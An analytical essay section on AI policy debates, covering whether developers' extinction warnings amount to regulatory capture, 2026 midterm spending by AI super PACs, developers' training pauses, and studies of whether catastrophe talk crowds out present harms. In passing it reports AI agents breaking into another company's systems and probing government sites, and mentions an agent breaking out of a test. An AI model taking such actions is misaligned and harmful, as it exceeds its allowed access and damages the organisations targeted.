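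SB 1047 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that the industry as a whole wants rules on catastrophic risk. The bill would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and let the state sue over catastrophic damage. Most of the large developers fought it. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation. If the large developers had wanted expensive safety rules to hold back smaller rivals, they would have had an obvious reason to support the bill, or at least to stay quiet.

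The record on SB 53 doesn't support the barrier claim either. Anthropic endorsed the law, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the invented cost of $5 million would be at most 1% of a company's revenue and would not fall on start-ups. The claim is more plausible for Amodei's later proposals. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that he wants governments to be able to stop the release of dangerous systems, and independent auditors to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A small company with a very capable model might struggle to pay for that, and a company that publishes its models could not withdraw one that later failed a test. Rivals also object that such rules would slow American AI and help China. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*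 (2026) reports that critics say Anthropic wants to hinder competition, while the company says its concern is authentic.

The same proposals count against the simplest version of the guardian claim, since a company that wanted to be left in charge would be unlikely to ask for a government veto over its products. The industry's collective behaviour fits the claim better. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which no court can enforce. Safety rules can also be written to shield companies that comply. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against some injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their models. People harmed by a certified model might then have found it harder to win compensation than under existing law.

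The evidence on distraction is mixed. xAI's choice is the closest match to what the critics describe, because it accepted European commitments on catastrophic risk and rejected those on copyright and transparency. Altman's warning in 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules were too burdensome, which Calo thought telling, also shows that a company can ask for attention to extinction and resist the law in front of it. (He withdrew the threat within days.)

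But when developers argue against rules on present harms, they mostly talk about China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the freedom to train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security, and in the same submission it asked for relief from state laws. The Justice Department made much the same argument when it sided with OpenAI against the *New York Times*. Neither relied on the threat of rogue superintelligence. Warnings of catastrophe could still help developers indirectly by taking up time at summits and hearings, but that depends on whether attention to one harm displaces attention to another, which experiments can test.

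The companies that lobby most are also not the ones that warn most about extinction. In federal disclosures for 2024, OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on lobbying and Anthropic about $0.7 million, while Meta, whose executives had not signed the extinction statement, reported more than $24 million. These sums cover every subject the companies lobbied on, but they suggest that officials in Washington were hearing much more from Meta, which plays down the risk of extinction, than from OpenAI and Anthropic, which talk about it.

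### The midterm elections of 2026

The dispute over preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws, drew heavy political spending in 2026. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Most of the figures below come from a syndicated report on NDTV Profit. Those for individual donors come from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Hindustan Times and Anthropic.

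| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards, and no preemption without a strong federal standard |
| Well-known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated non-profit; Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
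| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The two totals add up to at least $117 million, but the writer Molly White's tracker counted $79 million of AI super PAC money across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals probably include spending the tracker leaves out, such as money for state races. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

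Anthropic's part in this is easy to overstate. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) is misleadingly titled, because the company gave the money to Public First Action, a non-profit connected to the super PACs. Anthropic (2026) says neither of its two $20 million donations may be used to influence an election. Anthropic was also far from the only donor, as the non-profit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before the second donation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Still, if Anthropic pays for policy work and public education, other donors' money can go to campaigns. Amodei and some of his employees also gave directly to the super PAC. In April, Anthropic set up an ordinary political committee funded by staff contributions of up to $5,000 a year each,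 according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal election records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, slightly less than the sum of the figures above. This was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8 million that Leading the Future spent to defeat Bores did not elect an opponent of AI safety laws.

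The victory also hurt the winners. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped his plan to give another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said in October that he would not give again. Both networks then largely withdrew from competitive races. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

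In one late exception, groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million, depending on the count, supporting the Republican Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

A larger share of Leading the Future's candidates won, 85% against 59% for Public First's. This is a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed people who were going to win anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) explains the strategy as a way to buy or reward loyalty and improve the win rate. That loyalty is uncertain. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails for AI, and Byron Donalds, whom it helped to become governor of Florida, came out in favour of state regulation.

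Public First took more risks and had some expensive failures, including its support for Bores. It also helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law on discrimination by AI. Donors who care mostly about catastrophe therefore helped send to Congress a legislator best known for regulating a near-term harm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted to distract lawmakers from such harms.

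We can't tell from the results how much the money mattered. Democrats did well across the country, including in races where no AI group spent anything, and many campaigned against data centres. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler count $116 million in contributions from Andreessen and Horowitz over the cycle, mainly to Republicans, so the AI networks received only part of what their donors spent. Money can also help an industry that loses elections, because most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future therefore needs to win over far fewer senators to block a law than Public First needs to pass one.

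The contest shows that the AI industry has no single position on regulation and that each side's position suits its donors. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reports that Andreessen's firm invests in OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. The firm also invests in many start-ups that would rather not deal with 50 sets of state rules. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer and already does much of what a safety law would require, so such a law would cost it less than it would cost its competitors.

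Critics have a stronger case when they look at what the two networks left out. Both networks draw largely on technology money and promote AI. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists transparency, state laws, export controls on chips and high-risk uses among Public First Action's priorities, but not payment for authors or support for laid-off workers. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 against a Republican candidate in North Carolina, less than a twentieth of what Public First spent on Bores. Workers benefit indirectly from Public First's opposition to preemption, because a federal override could also remove state laws on hiring software and dismissals. But illustrators who wanted candidates to promise them licence fees had no AI network of comparable size supporting them.

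### The pauses and the calls to slow down

In August and September 2026 the leading developers held back some of their own work, which earlier critics had said they would never do. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*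 (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He proposed putting outside evaluators in the laboratories, agreeing on the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation with other countries, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk supported him within days, but Trump rejected the idea.

These pauses are better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter, because a developer that delays a model loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up. They are weaker evidence that the developer believes AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and any company in that position would worry about lawsuits and investigations, whatever it believed about extinction. The August pauses were also short, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after the last of them ended.

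Critics reply that the timing was convenient. GZERO Media argues that talk of overwhelming power builds excitement before a share sale, and that a slowdown appeals to companies that can't finance and build data centres fast enough. A developer that has to wait nine months for a data centre anyway, for example, would lose almost nothing if everyone agreed not to train a larger model during that time, and the agreement would stop a better-supplied rival from getting ahead. This argument is serious when applied to the calls for everyone to slow down, but less convincing when applied to OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model, because OpenAI gave up a product it could already have sold.

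Companies that promote their models by warning how powerful they are may attract investors, but they also risk government restrictions. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and its consumer equivalent, Fable, because of national security concerns, and the company had to negotiate to bring them back online, according to Mueller (2026) in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. The industry's opponents have also used the warnings against it. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own product could end humanity.

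The claim that warnings about AI risk are marketing is weakest when applied to employees. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, left before his equity vested, according to NDTV. He may be wrong about the danger, but he gave up money by leaving, and someone motivated by money would have waited for the share sale.

Anthropic's own record is mixed evidence for this argument. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not competitors did the same, which is a real concession if the evaluators can publish what they find. But in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company might do this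 because it sincerely feared a race it couldn't leave on its own, or because it mainly wanted to stay ahead, and outsiders can't tell which from this decision.

The developers' suppliers have been more straightforward. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown when King Charles brought AI executives together in Scotland. He said a company should hold back an unsafe product and "keep engineering". This may well be his honest view, but continued engineering would also keep his customers buying chips.

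### Why sincere people can still serve their interests

Calo, who knows many of the people who signed the extinction statement, thought most of them were sincere but that market forces also played a part. GZERO Media similarly thinks that AI leaders exaggerate partly real risks, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without noticing. Much of the argument about motives instead assumes that executives either believe their warnings or use them for advantage.

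The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mixture in the 1980s. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they removed legal competition. Neither group had to deceive the other. In AI, the believer and the beneficiary can be the same person. Someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful has reason to fear it and to start a company, and can use that expectation to appeal to investors. People who expect less of AI are less likely to do any of these things, so the heads of AI companies would tend to believe in its power even if none of them had considered the publicity value of saying so.

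A company's interests can affect which of its sincere beliefs it acts on. A chief executive might honestly worry about both engineered pandemics and illustrators losing their income. He can pay for biosecurity research and tell customers about it, but acting on his other worry would mean paying for every picture his company used. He could therefore fund a safety team and no licensing department without lying about either worry. This seems to explain why developers spend on safety and resist copyright claims better than a plan to distract legislators does, and it would apply in much the same way if every warning about extinction were true.

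Proof that a proposal's author is sincere would not answer the charge of regulatory capture. Doctors who support strict licensing may care a great deal about patients, but licensing still keeps out competitors. Legislators can learn more from a proposal's text than from its author's character. They can check whether developers choose their own auditors, whether small companies pay as much as large ones, and whether a company that passes a test escapes liability to the people it harms.

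Critics of regulatory capture disagree about the remedy. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. Townhall's columnist prefers competition to what he calls a "regulatory moat". But a government that refused to regulate because Anthropic favored regulation would be giving Andreessen and Brockman much of what they had paid for.

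## Whether attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms

Critics who object to the money and attention going to catastrophic AI risk often assume that present harms would otherwise get more of both. This claim of crowding out is hard to test because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a newspaper ran 100 articles on AI's dangers in 2022, five of them about extinction, and 300 in 2024, 45 of them about extinction. Its articles on present harms rose from 95 to 255, but their share fell from 95% to 85%. Each side could quote one of these figures, but neither figure shows whether crowding out occurred. That depends on whether the editors would otherwise have filled the extra 40 slots with stories about present harms, such as biased hiring software, or with an unrelated subject, such as football.

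People claim that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms in what individuals worry about, what newspapers and legislators discuss, and where money goes. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. A voter could read about rogue AI and stay just as worried about losing her job to AI, while her representative uses the committee's only free afternoon to discuss rogue AI instead of job losses.

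### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether attention to catastrophe reduces individuals' attention to present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

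Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The P values allow for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if its P value is below 0.05.

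| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only rating that fell was in the second study, where people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the third study, which was larger, did not repeat it. The true effect in the third study was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points, based on a calculation from the published coefficient and its unadjusted P value. A fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, but a small one is still possible.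 Hoes and Gilardi's title is a little stronger than their conclusion, which is that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

All the groups in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. A funder comparing human extinction with biased software would rate the impact of extinction as far greater, so participants were probably not weighing the harms the way funders do in their calculations.

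The experiments have other limits. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for three years. Participants can also rate every danger as more worrying at once, whereas a budget forces a choice, so someone who rates both dangers nine out of ten hasn't shown which she would fund first. Hoes and Gilardi asked about rankings and support for policies in some of the studies, but their main test of distraction relies on the ratings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

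The NBC exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, held after months of warnings from AI developers' employees, gives a rougher picture of public concern. Two-thirds of voters expected more harm than good from AI, but they didn't have to say which harm they meant, so someone who feared extinction and someone who feared a higher electricity bill would have given the same answer.

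Voters' views on data centres are more informative. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, although not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still mainly voted for Republican candidates. Earlier CBS polling linked the opposition to worries about the environment and local resources. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict the building of data centres.

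These are local, near-term worries, and voters clearly still had them despite the talk of extinction. We can't tell from the polls whether voters would have cared more about laid-off translators if nobody had mentioned extinction.

It is also hard to say where AI ranks among voters' priorities. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), from a conservative outlet, gives CNN's early figures for voters' top concern:

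39% (economy) + 32% (democracy) + 14% (immigration) + 8% (health care) + 4% (foreign policy) + 3% (crime) = 100%.

The other answers account for all the responses, so CNN probably didn't offer AI as an option. A voter who feared losing her job to AI would presumably have chosen the economy.

### What newspapers and legislators discuss

Present harms appear in news coverage far more often than extinction does. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, analysed 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles, compared with 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks (including discrimination, privacy and copyright) and 25.3% for economic risks (including job losses). An article could count in several categories.

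These figures probably understate coverage of catastrophic risk in the wider sense, because the researchers put chatbots that explain how to build biological weapons in a separate category for unsafe content. The language model they used to sort the articles was only moderately accurate, and paywalls and dead links kept them from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles they had selected. They also counted an article the same whether it led the front page or appeared at the bottom of the business section, so a few prominent stories about extinction could have had disproportionate influence.

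Existential risks got their lowest share of coverage in Africa. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries' existential framing of AI for ignoring people who already suffer in the global South. African outlets that publish in English don't seem to have adopted that framing.

Allaham and colleagues' totals cover the whole period at once, so they can't show whether one subject displaced another. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) looks at change over time in Sweden, using 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Three readers classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as not mainly about risk. After the release of ChatGPT, pieces about short-term risks increased much faster than pieces about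 long-term risks.

That is the opposite of what a simple version of crowding out predicts. But ChatGPT gave people reasons to write about both extinction and present harms, and present harms might have received even more coverage without the extinction debate. The sample is also tiny, and one person wrote all four of the long-term pieces by mathematicians. One of the researchers had co-written two of the 74 articles, one of them under a title to the effect that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, though a colleague classified both.

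Swedish politicians wrote none of the pieces about long-term risk. They more often wrote about AI without making risk their main point. In Britain, a House of Lords committee went further and rejected the focus on catastrophe that critics accuse politicians of having. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

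British ministers removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025, which is probably the clearest case of security work displacing work on a present harm within one institution. A single case can't show how common this is. A better test would be to count hearings and debates on each subject in several parliaments, before and after 2023, and check whether time spent on one fell when time spent on the other rose.

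### Searches, followers and grants

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes much of its evidence against the distraction argument from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about existential risk. The analysis draws on policies, web searches, social media followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Grunewald considered each of these weak evidence on its own, and several look different three years later.

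The main policy evidence was President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came after that spring's open letters about extinction and still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of hypothetical harms draws resources and legislative attention away from existing ones, called the order "quite comprehensive". The Bletchley summit a few days later fits the critics' claim better, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

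Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and fear of extinction can hardly have been his reason.

Swoboda and colleagues add an example from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. His decisions a year later could support the opposite argument, because he signed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, and within weeks vetoed the first No Robo Bosses bill, which addressed present harms. Nothing in his reasons for the veto suggests that signing SB 53 had made him less willing to regulate AI.

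Evidence from Google searches is mixed. Searches about algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose after spring 2023. Grunewald tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. For most topics, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, but a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright.

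The copyright result is the only finding that clearly supports the critics, and it concerns one of the harms they care about most. But it is weak, because people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the calculation assumes that no outside event affected both kinds of search except through interest in AI. A well-publicised lawsuit against a developer could easily make that assumption false.

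Several prominent critics, including Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023. The public quarrel evidently made both sides better known. This is the weakest of the five measures, because a critic can gain many followers without influencing legislation.

Grants are better evidence, since they cost the donor something. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, where Timnit Gebru works, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That raised its yearly support from

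$1m ÷ 3 ≈ $333,000 to $1.1m ÷ 2 = $550,000.

Its yearly support for the Algorithmic Justice League roughly quadrupled between the same two years, from about $114,000 to about $443,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, and Humanity AI followed with $500 million in 2025. Established foundations have therefore increased their funding for work on these harms, although safety funding has grown much faster.

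Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of the private money for AI safety, also fund work on global health and farm animals. If they stopped funding AI safety, they would most likely give the money to those causes, and illustrators would probably get none of it. Private spending on AI safety may well reduce funding for other work, but it is more likely to reduce funding for malaria nets than for copyright campaigns.

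The reasoning is weaker for governments, which divide one budget among many purposes. The British Treasury funded AI security and the AI Economics Institute in the same package, and it could have moved some of the money from one to the other. But if the security threats had been smaller, ministers might have cut taxes or repaired schools instead of spending more on economic research.

Environmentalism is the loosest of the comparisons. People seldom accuse those who worry about the worst effects of climate change of distracting from air pollution, even though air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Rich countries had largely controlled their air pollution before they took up climate change, and poor countries never forgot about theirs. But air pollution could still have received more attention if climate change had received less. The two problems also share a cause,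 so cutting emissions from coal helps with both, whereas no comparable measure would both pay authors and keep an AI system under control.

Grunewald later thought the dispute unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would stop arguing about whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. This is partly right, since few people would complain about research to prevent extinction if everyone thought it had a 10% chance of happening within a decade. But experts' estimates still differ enormously, and a legislator who has time for one bill this year can't wait for them to agree.

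### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues went through critics' articles and interviews and rebuilt the argument in a form they could check. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at both the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, and KU Leuven, where most of the others are also based. The institute has an obvious interest in the answer, so readers may want to check the paper's examples carefully, though they can judge its logic without knowing who wrote it.

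The argument has two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- it lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
- it leads politicians to concentrate on possible future developments when they propose laws.

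The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of doom, and they are very likely right. They also point out that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing dangers down. This is a good reply to the claim that AI executives owe their influence to talk of extinction, though such talk could still have added a little to it.

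Their evidence on how companies frame the debate is thinner. They mention that Google withdrew an image generator in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. Google's response shows that a company will deal with a present problem when it is embarrassing enough, but such a company could still prefer to talk to legislators about the distant future.

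Swoboda and colleagues rely on Newsom's 2024 decisions and Biden's order to show the effect on politicians, but later events have weakened both examples. The researchers were right that politicians can deal with both present and catastrophic harms. For example, NDTV Profit reports that, of two members of Congress whom Public First supported, Valerie Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and Celeste Maloy has introduced a bill on nuclear-related risks from AI.

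They also reject the second premise, because giving more attention and resources to one problem does not always leave less for another. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased or abusive material from training data might help with present harms but do nothing about existential risk. They conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported", which is a fair description of the evidence critics had offered.

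However, Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction leaves out the most straightforward reason to expect distraction, which is that people and institutions have limited time and attention. AI researchers who wrote against extinction fears in Noema in 2023 gave this reason, and added that people copy one another's choice of subject, so a whole society can end up focused on the same one. They were more worried about distraction from climate change and nuclear war than from AI's present harms. This version of the argument doesn't depend on scheming executives or extra investment. Swoboda and colleagues show that several popular arguments for distraction are weak, but attention to catastrophe could still reduce attention to present harms.

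### Measures that serve both aims

Many people on both sides think nobody has to choose between addressing catastrophic risk and addressing present harms. One reason is that ordinary abuses could lead to collapse, as Loi and colleagues describe, because a country whose citizens no longer trust what they see or hear would find it harder to respond to any catastrophe. Another is that separate efforts would be wasteful, as Price expects.

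Three measures come up often. Independent audits would give outsiders access to a developer's models and records. Through incident reporting, a regulator would learn what went wrong, whether an agent broke out of a test or a hiring program rejected nearly everyone over 50. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent damage by making them pay for what they cause. A government that wanted any of these for one kind of harm could extend it to the other fairly cheaply.

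How well audits and incident reporting address both present harms and catastrophic risk depends on how they are designed. An auditor checking for bias needs thousands of ordinary decisions and information about the people they affected, while one checking for loss of control needs to put the model in unusual situations, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. The two auditors could share an office, a contract and a legal right of access, but they would run different tests and probably need different training. Incident reporting serves both aims only if the law defines an incident broadly. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which would not normally include a biased hiring program.

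Liability works best for harms of moderate size. A rejected applicant can sue, and a company can afford to compensate her. But if a developer worth $10 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 1% of it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. A developer that considers only its finances would therefore take too little care over the largest risks. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy, but it couldn't compensate anyone for extinction.

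Other measures serve one aim almost exclusively. Paying every author whose book was used to train a model would not make the model easier to control. Licence fees might slow training slightly by making it more expensive, but a government could slow training far more directly. Retraining a laid-off translator does nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, and research on detecting deception in AI models does not help the translator pay her rent. Someone therefore has to decide how much money goes to each of these measures.

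Lawmakers may still have to choose between rules on catastrophic risk and rules on present harms when one law contains both, as the postponement of the EU's rules on hiring software showed. A combined bill can also attract more opponents. Banks might fight its lending rules and AI developers its testing rules, and together they might defeat a bill that neither could have stopped alone.

Skilled staff are probably harder to share between work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms than laws are. Suppose an institute has 40 people who can test the most advanced models. If it assigns 30 of them to cyber attacks and biological weapons, ten are left to check whether the models treat women and men alike. It could hire more, but it would have to compete with developers that pay much higher salaries. The shortage is less serious for bias, which university researchers can also study.

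Legislative time is also limited, but that alone is a poor excuse for delay. Britain's Parliament has passed no law on frontier models, so such a law can't have taken the time Parliament needed to settle the dispute over copyright.
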